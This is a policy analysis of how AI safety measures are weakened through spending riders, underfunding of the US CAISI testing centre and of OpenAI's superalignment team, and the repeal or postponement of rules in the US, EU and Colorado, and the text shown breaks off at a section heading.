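The attempt began in May 2025 as a plain ban. House Republicans put it into their main budget bill, in a section that also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems, partly with commercial AI (committee text in U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The ban would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, systems or automated decisions systems" (quoted in Axios, 2025). State attorneys general opposed it in a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson on 16 May, which the U.S. House of Representatives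 later included in a hearing record.

The House passed the bill, but the Senate was considering it under reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, senators can remove provisions from such a bill that have little to do with the budget. Axios noted at the start that the ban could be removed this way. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition, so that states wanting certain broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. He later tied the condition to $500 million in new money, though critics argued that the wording also endangered earlier grants.

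On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a deal to shorten the ban to five years had collapsed the day before, and even Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was certain to lose. Still, senators had voted directly on the provision, and almost none wanted to be on record supporting it.

After Congress declined to enact a funding condition, President Trump tried to get one through an agency. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered "onerous" and, to the extent that federal law allowed, to make states with such laws ineligible for BEAD money left over after construction. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions for their grants.

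About half of the BEAD money is at stake. NTIA expected $21 billion to remain after it had approved every state's construction plan, partly because the administration had pushed down building costs (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). States had hoped to spend it on things like training workers and connecting patients to doctors online. The pressure could be severe for states such as New Hampshire, which received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million remaining (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

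For most of 2026 the states waited for rules. In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators to expect them within a couple of months. In June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised them "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 3 September NTIA allowed states to spend some of the money on places that still lacked service, but it left for later guidance what else they could spend it on and which states were ineligible. That guidance had not appeared by 30 September, when six senators (three Democrats, two Republicans and an independent) were pressing for it.

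This delay makes the effect of the condition hard to judge. NTIA has not yet named the ineligible states, so no state has lost its share under the guidance, and a state that wants to sue has no refusal to challenge. States without AI laws are waiting too, so the delay gives no state a reason to repeal its law. But the threat may discourage legislators from proposing new laws, and a list of repeals would not show that.

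Colorado postponed its main AI law in August 2025, four months before Trump's order, so the order cannot explain that decision. If a state weakened its law after the order, the cause could still be lobbying, the cost of compliance or fear of a federal lawsuit, since the order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws. Attributing the change to the broadband condition would require evidence such as a budget estimate or a legislator's statement that cited the money.

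A separate dispute over BEAD suggests how a state might respond to an AI condition. In November 2025 NTIA added a term to its grants, known as Condition 50, that restricts states from enforcing certain laws on broadband prices, service terms and net neutrality (the rule that providers must treat internet traffic equally) against companies that receive the money. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) reported that consumer groups wanted California to refuse the grant unless NTIA removed the term. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported on 3 November that California had accepted the money but disputed the conditions. The state still wanted to enforce its rules. Condition 50 does not concern AI, but a state could try the same approach with an AI condition and leave the federal government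 to decide whether to withhold the money.

A court would first have to determine whether Congress or an agency imposed the condition. Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. An agency can add its own condition only if Congress has authorized it to. Opponents can point out that the 2021 broadband law doesn't mention AI. They can also cite the Senate's rejection of a condition of this kind, but courts give little weight to what a later Congress declined to pass.

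### The arguments over conditions

One argument for riders is that taxpayers can fairly object when an agency uses their money to campaign for a policy their representatives have not adopted. Congress can stop this faster through an annual spending law than through a new statute. Conditions on spending can also restrain presidents. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, defended the September stopgap as a step towards restoring Congress's authority after the administration had cut agencies on its own. "The power of the purse resides within the Congress," she said, according to Military Times' *House passes funding bill to avert government shutdown* (2026).

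Supporters of the AI condition add that companies need one national rule. IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025) describes their complaint that a "patchwork" of state laws hindered the department's own use of AI. Complying with many different laws could be expensive for a small developer.

A funding condition is a poor way to get a national rule because a state can refuse the money and keep its law. State laws would still differ, depending partly on which states need the money most. And a ban on state enforcement, without a federal standard, would leave companies with no rule in many areas. Congress can instead pass a law that directly overrides state laws, and members could then debate what should replace them. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Obernolte, takes this route with a section on the "federalization"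 of state laws about the development of AI models.

The main objection to riders is that they make policy without a direct vote. A member who dislikes one clause in a spending bill can rarely vote against it without also voting against money for hundreds of other things. In May 2026 the House voted 400 to 15 for a military construction and veterans bill that included a disputed clause about veterans' gun rights. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports that the few opponents cited such clauses. The vote doesn't show how many of the 400 members who backed the bill also supported the clause.

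Committees can also add riders by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. In 2025 House appropriators adopted an amendment under which NTIA "shall not approve" state broadband plans that set or encourage particular prices. They adopted it by voice vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Appropriations Passes FY26 Budget Impacting NTIA*.

A member can sometimes partly remedy this problem by forcing a separate vote on one clause. The result may be very different from what the bill's sponsors expected, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows. This worked in 2025 because opponents noticed the clause, had several weeks to organise and could offer an amendment. Opponents have none of these advantages when a rider first appears in a final negotiated text shortly before a shutdown.

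### Reading the fiscal 2027 Commerce, Justice and Science bill

The bill that funds NIST and NTIA is the obvious place to look for federal changes to AI safety measures. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version, dated 15 May 2026, by 32 to 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. The draft totals $81.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, compared with $77.3 billion in the House bill.

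Neither version had become law by mid-November. The stopgap was due to expire on 11 December, and Congress might need another one (Neenan, 2026, *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*). The table lists eight questions to ask of any spending bill and answers them for the House version.

| Question | What to look for | House bill for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | "Committee print", "reported" or a public law number | No: a committee has reported it |
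| How much does the agency get? | The agency's account, compared with last year's law | $1.3 billion for NIST, down 29.6% |
| How much of that is already assigned? | "Of which" and "shall be for" | More than a quarter of NIST's $1 billion research account goes to projects that members requested |
| What may officials not do with the money? | "None of the funds" and "no funds" | Dozens of bans, most of them in the general provisions at the end |
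| What must happen before they can spend it? | "Unless", "until" and "not more than" | ATF must meet its processing times to use more than 40% |
| How long does each ban last? | "This Act", "any other Act" and "hereafter" | Money lasts one year unless the bill states otherwise; some firearms bans have no end date |
| Can the agency move money away from a programme? | "Reprogramming" | Yes, after 30 days' notice to the committees |
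| Does the report add anything binding? | "In the report accompanying this Act" | Yes: some project lists and amounts |

The percentages for NIST come from different comparisons. The House Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, gives the 29.6% cut for the whole institute. The research account has about $725 million after members' projects are subtracted. To compare that figure with the previous year's, a reader would have to subtract that year's projects too. A reader can't tell from either number what would happen to the AI testing centre.

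The notice rule offers such a programme some protection. An agency must notify the appropriations committees 30 days before it uses reprogrammed money to eliminate a programme, reorganise an office or cut a programme's funding or staff by 5%. But the agency does not need the committees' approval, and it does not have to tell the public.

Several bans don't mention AI safety but could affect work on it. NIST could not fund research that uses high-performance computers in China. The White House science office could not work bilaterally with China on anything, including AI safety, unless a new law allowed it or the office certified that the work would not transfer sensitive technology or involve certain officials. The office would have to consult the FBI first and give the committees 30 days' notice. This ban is an annual clause, but Congress has renewed versions of it since 2011.

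Another ban would stop agencies from using the money to classify Americans' communications as misinformation. A federally funded project on AI-generated falsehoods could fall under this ban if researchers had to label real people's posts. As with the Dickey Amendment, the effect would depend largely on how cautiously officials read the text.

Neither the general provisions nor the NTIA and NIST accounts contain a clause on state AI laws or BEAD. If Congress enacted these parts of the House bill unchanged, the broadband condition would still rest on the president's order. Negotiators could add a clause later, so the final text will need the same check.

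Legislators could also add a rider that protects the states. Under a rider in the House bill, the Justice Department may not use its money to prevent states from implementing their medical marijuana laws. The same wording, applied to AI laws, would stop the department from spending that year's money on suing states over them.

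## How a measure is left standing but starved of money, staff or computing power

A rider at least appears in the text of a law. To find budget starvation, an outsider has to compare what a body must do with what it has to do it with. That takes four steps:

1. List the tasks that the government or company has assigned.
2. Estimate what the tasks cost.
3. Trace the money from the request to the appropriation to the spending.
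4. Count the staff and what they produce.

The first three steps give a coverage ratio, which is the money available divided by the cost of the tasks. A body with a budget of $10 million and tasks that cost $20 million can cover half of them. If the cost of the tasks grows to $40 million and the budget stays flat, the body can cover only a quarter, although nobody has voted for a cut.

### What the American testing centre has to do

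The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

CAISI's tasks grew in the meantime. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, relies on CAISI to keep the government informed about advanced AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, listed the tasks in the plan and in the commerce secretary's announcement of CAISI's new role, and estimated the cost of carrying them all out.

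| Work | Examples | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | Hire leading researchers, run hackathons | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | Tests for help with biological weapons and for hidden backdoors in foreign models | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI and run the tests | Regular tests of American and foreign models, research on AI use abroad | $13.7 million |
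| Share findings and coordinate | Work with industry and international standards bodies | $10.2 million |
| Everything else | Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts, computing power | About $32 million |
| Total | | Up to $84 million |

The think tank also priced a limited version of CAISI at $26 million. This version would run basic tests for the main risks but leave out many secondary tasks.

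These estimates come from an organisation that wants CAISI to grow. In April 2026 it joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups in asking the House Appropriations Committee for more money for NIST and CAISI. But its method can be checked. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee, or about $350,000 with benefits and other costs, and acknowledges that this is too much for administrators and too little for senior technical staff.

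In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST proposed adding 34 people to its AI work, at an average salary of about $146,000. At that salary, CAISI's tasks would cost less than $84 million, if NIST could fill the jobs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector.

The think tank also points out that the Action Plan does not bind agencies, because it only says what they "should" do. CAISI would break no law by leaving a task undone. The coverage ratio therefore measures how much of its own plan the government has funded, and a low ratio could mean the plan was too ambitious. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the 2024 tasks, so the ratio cannot show how far coverage has fallen since then.

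Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, gave a higher figure at the July hearing, saying CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". His bill provided $20 million. He had proposed raising that to $100 million when the House Science Committee considered the bill in June, but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need.

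At the same meeting, the House Science Committee gave CAISI another task in the bill, assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let CAISI hire enough technical experts to meet its obligations. The bill is not law, so CAISI does not have to do the new task yet. But the meeting shows how a body's tasks can outgrow its budget when a committee adds work without funding it.

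Inflation matters much less. NIST's submission raises its AI budget by 1.7% to cover higher costs, or about $170,000 a year on a $10 million budget.

### Why CAISI seems to have three different budgets

FedScoop gives CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 as $10 million, the upper limit of what Congress provided. The Institute for Progress gives about $15 million because it also counts $5 million of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. The think tank split the loan evenly between fiscal 2025 and 2026. NIST uses a third figure, a "base" of $11 million for fiscal 2027.

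The loan is a poor substitute for an appropriation. Since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. The loan to CAISI also predates the Action Plan and was for a narrower purpose. By the think tank's count, it ended with fiscal 2026. If Congress keeps the appropriation at $10 million and nothing replaces the loan, CAISI will lose a third of its money in fiscal 2027.

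The next table compares four possible budgets with the three estimates of what CAISI needs.

| Budget | Share of $26 million (limited version) | Share of $84 million (all tasks) | Share of $100 million (Obernolte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation) | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 58% | 18% | 15% |
| $20 million (Obernolte's bill) | 77% | 24% | 20% |
| $27 million (president's request for fiscal 2027) | 104% | 32% | 27% |

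The full list of tasks would cost 8.4 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, or 5.6 times its $15 million budget with the loan. Obernolte's figure is 10 times the appropriation. CAISI can't afford even the limited version on either budget.

### From the appropriation to the spending

The wording of an appropriation can make it smaller than it looks. According to Federal Budget IQ, the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI, but only "up to" $10 million of that was for CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI $6 million and still followed the instruction.

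The next figure to look for is obligations, the money an agency has legally committed, for example by signing a contract. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for all its AI work and obligated $38.2 million, or 75%, compared with 97% of its money for quantum technology and 98% for biotechnology. NIST also had 81 positions for AI work but used the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. These figures cover much more than CAISI, and they don't show why NIST committed its AI money more slowly. Slow hiring or a late start to new projects would explain it. In either case, a larger appropriation would not by itself have produced more tests that year.

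NIST kept the unspent money and planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI in fiscal 2026, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation. But delayed spending still limits testing, because an evaluator who starts work a year late cannot do pre-release tests on models released in the meantime.

Congress and the executive branch can also delay an agency's funding. Congress passed NIST's fiscal 2026 appropriation in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. The law requires NIST's director to provide a spending plan, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. In a June 2026 budget presentation, NIST (2026) included an executive branch review of that plan in its timeline.

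Suppose a testing body has money for ten new evaluators at $350,000 a year each, but cannot hire them until officials approve its plan on 1 July. By the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, it has spent $875,000 of the $3.5 million. The rest appears in the accounts as unspent, and a critic can argue that the body had more money than it could use.

Impoundment is the deliberate withholding of money that Congress has approved. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. In a "pocket rescission", the president makes the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. In August 2025 President Trump tried this with about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court let him keep withholding most of it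 while a lawsuit continued.

Rosa DeLauro and Patty Murray, the Democrats in line to lead the appropriations committees from January 2027, consider pocket rescissions illegal. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), they are likely to insist on limits in the next spending laws.

A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire. NIST carried $81 million of its research money from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026, which means that much of that account does not expire after a year. A slow review is therefore a more realistic danger for CAISI than a pocket rescission. The administration has also asked Congress to give CAISI more money, so it is less likely to deliberately refuse to spend CAISI's funds.

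The last step is to count what the body produces. NIST expected to publish four reports on tests of advanced models in fiscal 2027 on CAISI's base budget of $11 million, and eight if Congress granted the full $27 million. By 2029 it expected five and twelve, respectively. A count of reports doesn't measure their depth, and an agency that wants more money has a reason to forecast a large benefit from it. Still, outsiders can compare the forecast with what NIST publishes. If Congress provides the $27 million and NIST publishes only four reports, something other than the appropriation must have caused the shortfall.

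### What Congress did with NIST's budget

For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $325 million less for NIST than the year before, according to MeriTalk. Congress rejected the cut and raised NIST's total from $1,157 million to $1,847 million.

Almost all of that 60% increase went to projects that individual members of Congress had requested, such as university buildings. Without those projects, NIST's total rose by 2.3%, and the money for its own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Its AI budget still grew, from $51 million to $56 million, so Congress was protecting AI research at NIST in the same year that it held CAISI to $10 million. It seems more likely that Congress gave the centre low priority than that it was trying to shut it down.

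The request for fiscal 2027 would have cut the laboratories by $115 million but more than doubled CAISI's budget, to $27 million. (NIST's June presentation gives $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment.) The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) explains that AI was one of very few areas to gain. The Institute for Progress notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models.

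The House bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. It would cut NIST's total funding by 29.6%, or by 13.4% if members' projects are excluded. The Senate draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans has no separate figure for CAISI.

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the twelve regular spending bills for fiscal 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap until February or March, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

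This delay would in effect cut CAISI's requested funding, because a stopgap would hold it to about last year's rate of $10 million a year. Between October and the end of March, CAISI would receive about $5 million instead of the $13.5 million it would get at the requested rate. Congress could still approve the full $27 million in the spring, but CAISI would then have only half a year to hire people and spend most of it.

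NIST's managers can give CAISI more money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that they can redirect roughly 70% of the agency's research account. Another $16 million for CAISI would equal about 2% of the laboratories' budget. However, the committees told NIST to give CAISI "up to" $10 million in fiscal 2026, and agencies usually follow such instructions.

### Britain's promise and what followed

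The British government promised its testing institute more years of funding than Congress has promised CAISI. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a policy paper from November 2023, it said it would fund the institute each year for the rest of the decade at the 2024–25 level of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, provided the institute showed that it still needed that much public money.

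The correct baseline for this promise is the institute's 2024–25 allocation. The taskforce had begun earlier in 2023 with £100 million, but that was initial funding with no yearly rate attached. It therefore can't be compared with the roughly £66 million a year that the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gave as its funding in 2025 to show a cut of a third. The condition about need would let ministers reduce even the 2024–25 amount without breaking their word.

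The institute was also supposed to have priority access to new public computing facilities. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a network of computers for AI research. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the spending without budgeting for it. Some of the network still went ahead, including a large machine in Bristol, and in 2025 the government revived the biggest cancelled project, a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Anyone tracking only the institute's own budget would have missed these changes, because the computers were funded from a different budget.

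Even on the lower figure, the institute has several times CAISI's budget, though Britain is a much smaller country. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That figure depends heavily on what counts as the British budget. If the institute gets £66 million and total British public spending is about £1.3 trillion, the American equivalent is roughly $350 million. If only departments' day-to-day budgets count, about £500 billion, the equivalent is more than $900 million. CAISI's budget is far below all of these sums.

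### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen unnamed people later told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

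Unnamed sources who have fallen out with a company may exaggerate. Leike's public statement supports the claim that the team was short of computing power, but he gave no figure. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it gave the team.

It would also have to explain what the 20% meant. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The difference is large at a company that is growing quickly. If OpenAI's machines could supply 100 units of computing a year in July 2023, and its capacity then doubled every year, it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over four years, or 1,500 in all.

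| Reading of the promise | The team's total over four years | Share of all OpenAI's computing | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of one year's supply from the 2023 machines, spread over four years | 20 units | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% of the 2023 machines' supply in each of the four years | 80 units | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 300 units | 20% | 20% |

The team would get fifteen times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. The words "secured to date" rule out the most generous reading, because they fix the base in July 2023, but the other two remain possible. "Secured" could include machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise both lower totals.

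A company that plans to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year can refuse every request in the first and still claim to be keeping its promise. OpenAI could no longer make that claim about this team after disbanding it in the first year.

In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but the 20% was no longer a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by a particular date, which could make the promise much larger. The work that counted towards it had also grown from one research problem to anything OpenAI calls safety, which might include filtering harmful content in ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore meet the new promise with work it was already doing and devote none of the computing power to controlling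 AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by promising a set number of chip-hours per quarter for a named kind of research. It might reasonably have resisted that, since a fixed number could be too high or too low within a year. But it could have published how much computing power its 20% represented and reported each year how much the team had used.

### Telling starvation from thrift

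A small budget does not prove that a measure is being starved, because managers can have good reasons to refuse requests and some bodies ask for more than they need. The table lists the evidence that helps to distinguish starvation from justified refusal.

| What to check | Points to thrift | Points to starvation |
|---|---|---|
| The list of tasks | Managers drop or narrow tasks openly when they cut money | The tasks stay or grow while the money does not |
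| Comparable work | Everyone takes a similar cut | The safety work shrinks while its neighbours grow |
| Output | The body does the same work more cheaply | Reports arrive late, get thinner or stop |
| Refused requests | Managers give reasons and suggest a cheaper way to do the work | Managers refuse repeatedly and leave the deadline unchanged |
| Unspent money | The body has finished its work and returns what is left | The body has work to do but cannot get approval to spend or hire |
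| Published figures | Outsiders can see the allocation and the spending | Managers repeat the promise but do not publish the amounts |

When a developer is growing, its safety team's share of computing power matters as well as the team's total. A developer whose computing power doubles every year can starve the team by keeping its allocation fixed. Government safety bodies need a different comparison, because a legislature that cuts everything by 10% may be treating its safety body fairly.

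This evidence makes a fairly strong case against OpenAI. The company was expanding quickly, the team's leader complained publicly of a shortage, and OpenAI never published the allocation. The case is weaker on the refusals and the size of the shortfall, because both rely on anonymous accounts.

CAISI is harder to judge. Its tasks have grown much faster than its appropriation, but the administration has asked for more money, both parties in the House Science Committee want to provide it, and NIST publishes its plans in enough detail for outsiders to check them. No one promised CAISI $84 million, either. The final law for fiscal 2027 will be better evidence than the past three years of flat funding, because Congress now has a specific request to consider and the loan has run out. If Congress gives CAISI $10 million again and keeps all its tasks, it will be knowingly choosing to leave a shortfall.

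## How governments repeal, postpone and redefine what they promised

A government can withdraw a safety measure without cutting its funding, by repealing it, postponing it or changing its purpose. It can also fail to produce a measure it promised, as Britain has so far done with a law on the most powerful AI models.

### Repeal: the 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned AI work to dozens of federal agencies. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. Its opening statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, but does not mention AI. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*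 attributes it to concerns that Biden's order stifled innovation.

The strongest duty in Biden's order applied to any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The company had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. That duty ended at once. The department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

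A finished rule would have survived the revocation. To remove it, the department would normally have had to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court could review. Congress can cancel a recent rule faster under the Congressional Review Act, but both houses have to vote to cancel it.

Trump's order did not undo what agencies had already done under Biden's order. Two days later, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) treated the future of the agencies' projects as uncertain. On 23 January, Trump signed a second order that set up a process for revoking those actions, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025).

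| Duty under the 2023 order | What agencies had done by January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report on the training and testing of the largest models | Proposed a permanent rule | Ended at once |
| Commerce writes a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models | Proposed the rule | The instruction to finish it ended at once |
| NIST writes guidance on the risks of generative AI | Published it in July 2024 | Stayed available, but nobody has to follow it |
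| Agencies check their own risky uses of AI | The White House budget office issued binding instructions in March 2024 | The office replaced them in April 2025, keeping some checks for "high-impact" uses |
| Federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA use suppliers that screen orders | The White House science office published a framework in 2024 | In May 2025 Trump told the office to revise or replace it |

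The AI Safety Institute also survived, because the commerce secretary had already set it up inside NIST. Completed work therefore survived the revocation, but the new administration could still undo it. The guidance lasted longest and was also the easiest for companies to ignore.

Trump could revoke Biden's order with only his signature, as a president can with any executive order. Because part of the order rested on emergency-powers law, he had to inform Congress of the revocation, but he didn't need its consent. Congress received the formal report eight weeks later, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). If the same duties had been in a statute, opponents of repeal in the Senate could have used the filibuster to require 60 votes.

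### Postponement: the EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. The most detailed requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to choose employees or decide who gets credit. The provider of such a system must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the data used to develop it, keep records and design it so that a person can oversee it.

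These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device has until 2 August 2028. The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems but twelve for products, because the original Act already gave products until August 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* instead measures both delays from August 2026.

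The Omnibus left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. It also added new prohibited practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing mainly that technical standards were not ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would explain how to measure it. The Act presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the duties that standard covers. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Some member states had also failed to appoint the authorities to enforce the duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus's aims as reducing the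 regulatory burden and dealing with "acknowledged implementation challenges".

Critics replied that the duties are in the Act itself, so a company can comply without a standard. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies are late. The Commission had also caused part of the problem. It was supposed to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but draft guidelines appeared only around the time of the final Omnibus text, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

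The EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion on the proposal early in 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). They were concerned about delaying the core duties and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some of them, such as transparency.

The Commission's argument is strongest for small companies, which cannot easily pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" means. But it supports waiting only until the standards are ready, whereas the final law sets fixed dates. The Commission had proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems start six months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were available, and in December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept only the final dates. Companies can now plan for a fixed date, and the Commission cannot delay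 the start by withholding its confirmation. But the duties for stand-alone systems will not start until December 2027, even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

The delay will also exempt some systems for good. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that reached the market before the start date unless its provider later makes significant changes to its design. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarifies that a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before that date can keep selling identical units afterwards. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the new duties. The exemption matters less for AI that changes often, because significant design changes end it. The Act also sets a separate final deadline for systems meant for public authorities.

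### How Colorado's delay became a repeal

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, the Colorado AI Act. It covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a home. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users also had to run a risk-management programme and assess their systems every year. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

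Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before that date. They could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they agreed only to postpone the law to 30 June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis worried the law would be expensive for businesses and for state and local government.

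The extra months gave opponents time to go to court. xAI challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). Meanwhile a working group of legislators and officials was trying to break the deadlock, and on 14 May Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced the original.

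Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It also drops the risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies must still keep records and tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and must write detailed rules, which the old law allowed but did not require.

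Colorado withdrew the preventive part of its promise but kept much of the disclosure part. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants will have to tell them so, but the law will not require it to check the tool for bias first. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, though an applicant may find it hard to prove discrimination if nobody has tested the tool.

The duties in Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The law that replaced it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

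Polis had wanted changes from the start, so the postponement was not the only cause of the repeal. But a law is easier to repeal before it takes effect. Nobody has used its protections yet, so nobody can point to a right they are about to lose. Companies that have paid to comply with a law sometimes defend it, because a repeal would help rivals that have not paid. But a company that expects another delay has little reason to spend the money. Each delay also gives opponents another legislative session, and perhaps another election, to try again.

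We can judge whether a delay is going the same way by asking what the extra time is for and whether anyone is using it for that. Colorado legislators used it to renegotiate the duties. In the EU, the stated purpose is to finish the standards, and the main high-risk duties are still in the Act. If the standards are still missing in mid-2027 and the Commission has not written its own specifications, a second postponement would be hard to defend as preparation.

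### Redefinition: the American and British institutes

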